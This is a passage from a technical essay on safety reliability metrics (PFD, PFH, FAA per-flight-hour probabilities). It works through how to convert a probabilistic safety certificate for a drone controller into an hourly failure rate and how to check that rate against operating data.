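The product equals λ at two demands per test interval and exceeds λ when demands are more frequent. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 set a second boundary at this point, also classing a function as high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as tests. The later edition dropped that criterion and kept only the calendar-based one.

At high demand, Lundteigen and Rausand use the PFH as an upper bound on the frequency of hazardous events. The PFH may have to include faults that the system detects by itself, because the next demand may arrive before the repair is finished. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, with one demand a week and a 24-hour repair, a demand arrives during the repair about 14% of the time. Engineers can leave these faults out if the machine stops safely as soon as it detects one.

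### Choosing between the two measures

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, permits either measure for high-demand functions but gives no guidance on which to use. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) examine the consequences in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*.

Their example is a drum that collects gas from a plant and sends it to a flare. Two to five times a year, the pressure rises so far that an automatic valve has to open. If the valve stays shut, a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure. The drum outlet may stay shut when it should open at most once in 10,000 years. Their figures imply that the backup fails on 1% of occasions, so the automatic valve may fail when needed at most 0.01 times a year. They also work out the consequences for higher demand rates:

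| Demands per year | Required PFD | Level | Tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | SIL 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.002 | SIL 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | SIL 2 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 | 36 |

Every row requires 1.8 tests per demand. If the tolerable frequency were ten times lower, every row would require 18 tests per demand, which is 359 tests a year in the last row. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such schedules unrealistic and point out that the tests would wear out the equipment.

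Stated as a PFH, the same limit of 0.01 per year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1 at any demand rate. The PFH of a system with no redundancy is its rate of hidden faults, here 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and testing doesn't reduce it. The valve would therefore miss the PFH target however often someone tested it, although it meets the PFD target with the tests in the table. By the more exact formula, those tests keep hazardous events to about 0.0084 a year, below the limit, so the PFD calculation leads to the right conclusion and the PFH calculation is too pessimistic.

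The note recommends that operators count successful responses to real demands as tests, alongside regular tests, whichever measure they use. It calls for an industry guideline on how to do so but gives no rule for choosing between the measures. Regardless of that choice, a high-demand SIL 2 function must keep working after one hardware fault, while a low-demand one need not.

### Average probability per flight hour

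In AC 25.1309-1B, its August 2024 guidance on airplane systems, the FAA defines the average probability per flight hour for a failure condition, such as the loss of all braking. It is the number of times the condition should occur over the life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total flight hours. Applicants normally calculate it as

P(failure condition on an average flight) / average flight duration.

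The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failure conditions, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. The 10⁻⁹ limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to airplane systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷. They later assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, so 10⁻⁹ applies to each condition separately. According to the FAA, meeting the number alone isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

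The calculation starts with an average flight, divided into phases such as takeoff, climb and cruise. If a component has failure rate λ₁ during a first phase of length T₁, λ₂ during a second phase of length T₂ and so on, it fails during the flight with probability

1 − exp(−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + …)).

The applicant combines the components' failure rates, averages the result over many flights and divides by the flight duration. These rates should be constant, measured after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out. Using an average flight can mislead, because a slow leak may be harmless on a flight of average length but critical on a longer one. In such cases the FAA asks for a better model.

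### A hazard that lasts half an hour

The exposure time of a failure is the part of operating time during which it can occur. The FAA calls this "at risk time" and uses "exposure time" for the interval between two moments when an item is known to work. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* gives the example of a system with a hazard rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour in the first 30 minutes of each flight and zero afterwards. The probability of failure per flight is 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸, whatever the length of the flight.

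On 10-hour flights, the average probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the limit for a catastrophic failure. On 2-hour flights it is 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit, because an airplane with the same system takes off five times as often per flight hour. Over 10 million flight hours, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 on 10-hour flights and 0.05 on 2-hour flights.

The FAA's guidance contains a special rule for such cases, which leads to a different answer. If a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, the applicant should not average the risk over the whole flight, but should divide the probability per flight by one hour:

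| Average flight | Divided by flight duration | Divided by one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 30 minutes | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Under this rule, the system misses the limit by a factor of ten on every airplane. The rule prevents a long, uneventful cruise from diluting the takeoff risk, but it is more lenient than the other rule on flights shorter than an hour.

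MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* objects that the one-hour rule rests on a misunderstanding of why the probability is divided by flight duration. The division puts airplanes with long and short flights on an equal footing, so that one limit produces the same number of accidents per flight hour. The article, whose author helped write the latest update of the industry's assessment guide, also criticises the rule for departing from European practice. MathPages is right if the aim is to predict accidents per flight hour, but the one-hour rule limits the risk of each takeoff, which is what matters to someone about to board. A certificate for a landing manoeuvre raises the same question of whether to measure risk per hour or per event, because its failure bound applies to each landing.

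### Failures that outlast a flight

A backup pump that fails silently stays failed until a mechanic checks it. The probability that it is out of order therefore grows from flight to flight. If Pₖ is that probability at the end of flight k, and each flight lasts T hours, then

Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ + (1 − Pₖ₋₁)(1 − e^(−λT)).

If a backup pump fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, flights last 2 hours and the pump is checked every 500 flights, it has a 2 × 10⁻⁶ probability of failing on any given flight. The probability that it is out of order rises to 0.001 by the 500th flight and averages 0.0005 over all 500. The PFD formula gives the same average with τ = 1,000 hours. If the main pump also fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour and losing both is catastrophic, the average probability of a catastrophic failure is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the limit. Checking only every 5,000 flights would raise it to 5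 × 10⁻⁹, above the limit. For such hidden failures, the FAA accepts designs in which the failure rate times the time between checks is at most 1/1,000, which the shorter interval just satisfies.

MathPages argues that the published Appendix F, which sets out this calculation, no longer works for hidden failures. Its formula divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the number of flights, whereas earlier drafts averaged the probability over all flights. If that flight is the last of the 500, the result is 0.001/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is the probability that the pump fails on a given flight. The average probability that it is out of order is 250 times higher. MathPages illustrates the difference with a fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If each fault lasts 10 flights, 70 flights take place one failure away from catastrophe, compared with 70,000 if each lasts 10,000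 flights.

A hidden failure can also invalidate a repeated certificate, as a bent rotor does, but without anyone noticing.

### Random failures and design faults

IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures, such as a transistor burning out, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or manufacture. All software failures count as systematic. According to the IEC draft, the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The standard instead prescribes methods for avoiding and controlling them, and a team that meets all the requirements may claim the target for its SIL. Under the FAA's similar approach, applicants deal with errors in complex systems through disciplined development and checking. The FAA counts a design error as a possible cause of failure but not as a failure itself.

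This raises an objection to converting any certificate into a PFH. A neural controller with fixed weights is software. If a gust pushes the drone into a wall while every part works as built, the same gust in the same state would cause the same crash every time. The crash then looks like a design fault, which a calculation based on component failure rates does not include.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* answers the general form of this objection. Software that fails on a particular input will always fail on it, but if the inputs arrive at random, so do the failures. A certified exit probability has the same structure, since the design is fixed and the disturbances are random. If the resulting failures occur independently at a constant rate, they form a Poisson process, and the chapter equates that rate with the PFH. The FAA's accepted probabilities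 for random weather also include 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for gusts and turbulence at the design limit.

The match with the PFD is looser. According to the chapter, software that restarts instantly after each failure is never unavailable, so its PFD would be zero even if it failed on one demand in ten. However, under a note to the standard's definition, the PFD also includes failures that the demand itself causes, such as when a neural controller for emergency braking reacts to an obstacle but stops too late. An engineer would have to add the certified bound on such failures to the λτ/2 from hidden hardware faults.

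The reply is sound, but it covers only exits from the safe set that the model's own disturbances cause. The proof assumes that the sensors, processor and motors work, so their random failures need a separate PFH. It also leaves several systematic failures without any number:

- The model may be wrong, for example because the engineer underestimated the gusts.
- The safe set may be wrong, because someone measured the corridor badly.
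- The program on the drone may differ from the network in the proof, or the verification software may contain a bug.

The draft third edition also sorts AI software into classes. It applies directly to class I, and to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it provides SILs only for the hardware that runs the software.

Most of the drone's failure rate almost certainly comes from failures the calculation doesn't cover. The calculated rate is negligible compared with the chance that someone entered the wrong standard deviation in the model.

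## What hourly rate does "0.99 over 100 steps" become?

A certificate of 0.99 over 100 steps becomes at most 3.6 failures per hour if the controller acts ten times a second and each window starts as soon as the last one ends. If the machine makes the certified manoeuvre only twice a day, the rate is at most 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 4,000 because they assume different numbers of windows per hour, which the proof does not specify.

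### The conversion in six steps

1. Name the dangerous event and find an upper bound p on its probability in one window. For a reach-avoid certificate, decide whether a late arrival is dangerous.
2. Fix the length of a step in seconds.
3. Establish the reset: show that every window begins in the start set, including the first window after a failure.
4. Find the mean cycle length, which is the average time from one start to the next. If it is uncertain, use a lower limit, because shorter cycles mean more starts.
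5. Find how many cycles start per hour. In continuous use this is 3,600 divided by the mean cycle length in seconds. In use on demand it is the demand rate.
6. Multiply p by the number of cycles per hour.

The conversion has to use the model's step length. The corridor drone's gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per step, and its controller halves the distance from the centre line at each step. Running that controller ten times as fast would change both numbers, so the drone would need a new certificate.

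Restarting a computer doesn't always reset its state completely. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, passes on the observation that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uninitialised at start-up, as a seed for random numbers. Some data from the previous run therefore survives. In some nuclear protection systems, however, the software returns to a fixed initial state after every use.

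The fifth step has to use the same kind of hour as the target, whether flight hours or calendar hours. If a drone flies three hours a day, 3.6 failures per flight hour are 0.45 per calendar hour. If the same drone makes two certified landings a day, the rate is 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per calendar hour, or 0.0067 per flight hour.

### Back-to-back windows

At 10 steps a second, a window of 100 steps lasts 10 seconds, so an hour contains 360 windows. Each window has a failure probability of at most 0.01, which gives a bound of 360 × 0.01 = 3.6 failures per hour. At 1 step a second the bound is 0.36 failures per hour, and at 100 steps a second it is 36. The 3.6 is a rate, not a probability, and it means that failures are at least 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) apart on average.

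This calculation divides p by the window length T, which is correct if every window takes up its full 10 seconds, so a drone that fails after 4 seconds would have to wait another 6 before restarting. If it restarts immediately, more windows fit into an hour. In the worst case, failed windows take no time, and the bound becomes p/((1 − p)T), or 3.64 per hour. Neither calculation assumes independent windows or a constant hazard rate.

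The other common formula, −ln(1 − p)/T, gives 3.62 per hour and concerns the first failure. By the repetition rule, the drone survives m windows with probability at least (1 − p)ᵐ, so its average failure rate over any whole number of windows is at most 3.62 per hour. Using that number as the hazard rate at every moment also requires assuming that the risk is spread evenly over the window, but the certificate allows the entire 0.01 to fall in the first second.

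Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the logarithmic formula for software that processes a fixed number of inputs per second. They state that the formula assumes every input is equally likely to cause a failure. If that assumption doesn't hold, an assessor has to estimate the failure probability separately for each point in the mission.

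With p = 0.01 the three formulas nearly agree, but with p = 0.5 they give 180, 250 and 360 failures per hour.

### A manoeuvre made twice a day

Two landings a day, each with a failure probability of at most 0.01, give

2 × 0.01 / 24 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour,

or about one failure every 50 days. Twice a day is 730 demands a year, far above the one a year at which IEC 61508 switches from a probability per demand to a frequency per hour. The switch makes sense here. Read as a PFD, 0.01 sits on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, which sounds respectable for a drone that may crash seven times a year. The hourly figure is 83 times too high even for SIL 1.

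*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives targets of 10⁻³ per demand for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft flight control.

Each demand must also begin in the start set, which is harder to arrange than a reset between back-to-back windows. An emergency landing, for example, begins because something has already gone wrong, perhaps strong wind or a low battery, and the drone may be far off course by then. If a fraction q of demands begin outside the start set, the failure probability per demand can be as high as p + q. With a certificate of 99.9999% and two demands a day, the bound rises from 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour if one demand in a thousand begins outside the start set. Improving the certificate would barely reduce it.

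When different conditions have different certificates, the bound per demand is a weighted average. If the failure bound is 0.001 for day landings and 0.05 for night landings, and one landing in ten is at night, the average is 0.0059, of which night landings contribute 0.005. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components, also uses a separate failure probability for each situation instead of one global rate.

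### The cases side by side

| Certificate and use | Failure bound per window | Windows per hour | Failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps at 1 per second, back to back | 0.01 | 36 | 0.36 |
| 100 steps at 10 per second, back to back | 0.01 | 360 | 3.6 |
| The same, with arrival after 30 steps on average | 0.01 | 1,200 | 12 |
| 100 steps at 100 per second, back to back | 0.01 | 3,600 | 36 |
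| Manoeuvre made twice a day | 0.01 | 0.083 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99.9999% certificate, 10-second cycles | 10⁻⁶ | 360 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99.9999% certificate, twice a day | 10⁻⁶ | 0.083 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Corridor drone with the steep barrier, 10 steps per second | 5.5 × 10⁻¹² | 360 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The third row differs from the second because the risk belongs to the cycle and not to the deadline.

The 99.9999% rows use the highest probability that Badings and colleagues verified. Their certificates have no time limit, so the 10-second cycle needs separate evidence.

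The steep barrier's conditions hold throughout the flight, so the drone in the last row doesn't need to return to the centre line every 10 seconds. The barrier's slack of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, multiplied by 36,000 steps, gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The drone has to restart from the centre line only after a crash and repair.

### Working back from a target

Dividing the target by the number of windows per hour gives the failure probability that a certificate has to prove:

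| Target per hour | Per 10-second window | Per demand, at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

A 99.9999% certificate therefore meets a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour if the machine makes the manoeuvre twice a day. If the machine repeats the manoeuvre every 10 seconds, the certified failure rate is 36 times too high even for a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour. With a certificate of 0.99, the machine could make the manoeuvre only about once every eleven years and still meet 10⁻⁷ per hour.

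Butler and Finelli do the same calculation for single inputs. To keep the failure probability at 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, software that processes 10 inputs a second can fail on each input with probability at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. The steep barrier's slack is about 20 times larger.

Failure bounds this small may still be provable. A logarithmic certificate has to rise by 13.8 between the start set and the unsafe states to prove 99.9999%, and by 26.6 to prove a failure bound of 2.8 × 10⁻¹². For the drone, raising the barrier's steepness from 30 to 35 lowers the bound to about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, well below 10⁻⁹.

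### Between the samples

The discrete-time rates count only failures at the sampling instants, so they omit any failure in which a drone brushes a wall between samples and is back in the corridor a tenth of a second later.

Fritz (2025), in *First Passage Problem*, calculates the size of this effect for a particle that diffuses between two boundaries. Let ρ be the width of the gap divided by the particle's typical movement between checks. A particle that starts in the middle first touches a boundary after ρ²/4 checks on average. The first check that finds it outside comes later, after about

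ρ²/4 + 0.583ρ + 0.574

checks. With its controller switched off, the corridor drone behaves like this particle, with ρ = 2/0.1 = 20. It touches a wall after 100 steps on average, but an observer who looks once per step first sees it outside after 112.

Checking 100 times as often makes the relative error only ten times smaller. The same problem affects simulations. *Monte Carlo Approximations of Time-Nonlocal Diffusions in Bounded Domains* (2026) finds that missed crossings are the dominant error when simulating Brownian motion with drift. Modali and Tanaka (2026), in *Higher-Order Approximation of Exit Functionals in Sampling-Based Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, reduce the error by using more accurate equations for each step and taking smaller steps near the boundary.

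With the controller on, the relative error is much larger, because the drone seldom reaches a wall and hardly ever stays there. Take the version of the drone whose controller acts continuously and whose position, sampled once per step, follows the original equation. A theorem by Pickands, which *Pickands' constant at first order in an expansion around Brownian motion* (2016) restates, gives the probability that a normally distributed random path exceeds a high level at some moment. For paths of the drone's kind the constant in the theorem is 1, as *Ruin Theory Problems in Simple SDE Models with Large Deviation Asymptotics* (2023) notes. The number of contacts per step is then approximately

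ln 2 × 8.66² ≈ 52

times the probability of being beyond a wall at one chosen instant. (The walls are 8.66 standard deviations away, and ln 2 is the rate at which the controller pulls the drone back.) The drone therefore touches a wall about 8.8 × 10⁻¹² times per hour, where the sampled model gave 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. The certified 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ is still above the higher figure, but only because the bound was loose. The discrete-time theorem doesn't guarantee it.

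The continuous-time barrier condition of Anand and colleagues does cover every instant. For the steep barrier B, the expected rate of change per step length is

30 B(x) (0.0185 − 0.277x²).

Its largest value, 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, occurs about 0.18 metres from the centre line. Over an hour this gives a bound of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, about 30% higher than the discrete-time bound.

This proof assumes a controller that reacts at every instant. Cosner and colleagues object that continuous-time guarantees generally need "functionally infinite bandwidth", while real robots sense and act at intervals. For systems without random disturbances, *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) avoids the problem by adding a safety margin to the condition at each sample. The margin is large enough to keep the system safe while the controller holds its output constant until the next sample.

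*Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) takes the more relaxed view that violations between samples can be inconsequential when the sample rate is high. Whether they matter depends on the dangerous event defined in the first step of the conversion. Pipes won't freeze if a room spends half a second just below 0 °C, but a spinning rotor may break if it touches a wall for a hundredth of a second.

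### Errors in the model

If, at every state, the model's next-state distribution differs from the real one by at most d in total variation, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than d, then the failure probability over T steps differs by at most Td. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its model of the world, proves the result behind this by running the model and the real system side by side. With their random disturbances matched as closely as possible, they move to different states with probability at most d at each step, so they separate within T steps with probability at most Td. Until they separate, either both have failed or neither has.

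According to *RECREG* (2026), the model's error per step must be within about ε/H for the safety probability over H steps to be accurate to within ε. *State-Based Confidence Bounds for Data-Driven Stochastic Reachability Using Hilbert Space Embeddings* (2020) estimates safety probabilities from sampled data, and the error in its estimates also grows in proportion to the number of steps.

At ten steps a second, a model error of d can add as many as 36,000d failures per hour. An increase that large can occur. In the earlier example of a 2-metre push once in a billion gusts, d is 10⁻⁹ and the drone crashes about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. To keep the increase below 10⁻⁹ per hour, d would have to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. An event with that probability per step happens about once in 114,000 years of flight, so wind records can't rule it out.

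For more ordinary errors the rule is too crude. If the gusts' standard deviation is off by 1%, d is about 0.005, and over 100 steps the rule only limits the extra failure probability to 0.5. Recalculating the failure rate is more informative. If the true standard deviation is 0.12 metres instead of 0.10, the drone is beyond a wall at a sampling instant about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, almost ten times the certified bound. An engineer who can't measure gusts to within 20% should therefore prove a larger bound that holds for the whole range of plausible gusts.

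Converting a differential equation into a step equation can also introduce errors. Neustroev and colleagues compare a step equation that removes half of the state at each step with the differential equation it resembles, which removes only 39% over the same time. With the drone's noise strength, the step equation's probability of being beyond a wall at a given instant is about 300,000 times as high as the differential equation's, so the step equation is pessimistic in this case.

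### Faults outside the model

Hardware faults add to the certified bound. Lundteigen and colleagues use a rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for the flare system, which is the sum of 10⁻⁶ for the pressure sensor, 10⁻⁷ for the logic unit and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the valve. They describe these figures as hypothetical but close to real data. If the drone's sensor, computer and motors had the same rates, hardware faults would add about 2,000 times the steep barrier's bound, so a better proof would not noticeably lower the total.

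Other faults come from dependencies nobody knows about. Ladkin describes software whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No certificate would have covered this, because a model includes only the influences its author thought of.

### Checking the rate against operating data

A machine with a constant failure rate λ has probability exp(−λn) of running for n hours without failing. That probability falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. For 99% confidence, Ladkin replaces the 3 with 4.6.

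| Upper bound to confirm, per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95%) | Time for one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.83 | 50 minutes |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,300 | 11 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 171,000 years |

The 0.99 certificate in the first row gives a weak hourly bound. Fifty minutes of flight without a crash support the same rate, though only for the conditions during those fifty minutes. At the other end of the table, a fleet of 1,000 drones would still need 171 years to confirm the steep barrier's bound.

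Contradicting a small bound is much quicker. If the rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the probability of a crash in the first 1,000 hours is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, whether or not failures are independent. A single crash in that time would be strong evidence that the drone doesn't meet the bound. Contradicting a large bound takes more failures. If failures are independent and the rate is 3.6 per hour, the probability of ten or more crashes in an hour is only 0.4%, but bad weather could cause that many even if the average rate is within the bound.

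If a crash happened because a battery died, the certificate may still be correct, and the estimate is missing a hardware failure rate. If every component worked, the certificate's assumptions are in doubt. The gusts may have been stronger than in the model, or the window may have begun outside the start set. The operating log needs enough detail to tell these cases apart. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that record that a vehicle's safety monitor failed, but not whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

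Counting demands can be just as awkward. If a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that an assessor then has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and that the answer depends on a simulation model.

Ladkin also requires that every failure be recorded and that the recorded inputs have the same distribution as future inputs. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the operating history but sometimes occurs in the new application, even a perfect record is no guide to the failure rate.

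Functions that act on demand are easier to test, because a test team can create demands instead of waiting for them. For the landing made twice a day, a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows a failure probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per landing. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes 2.5 million landings without a failure. That would take 3,400 years in normal service, but at 10 seconds per landing one test rig could finish in 289 days, and ten rigs in a month. Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't be sped up this way for a flight-control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second. Rig landings must also start from the same mix of states as real ones, including the difficult states that emergencies produce.
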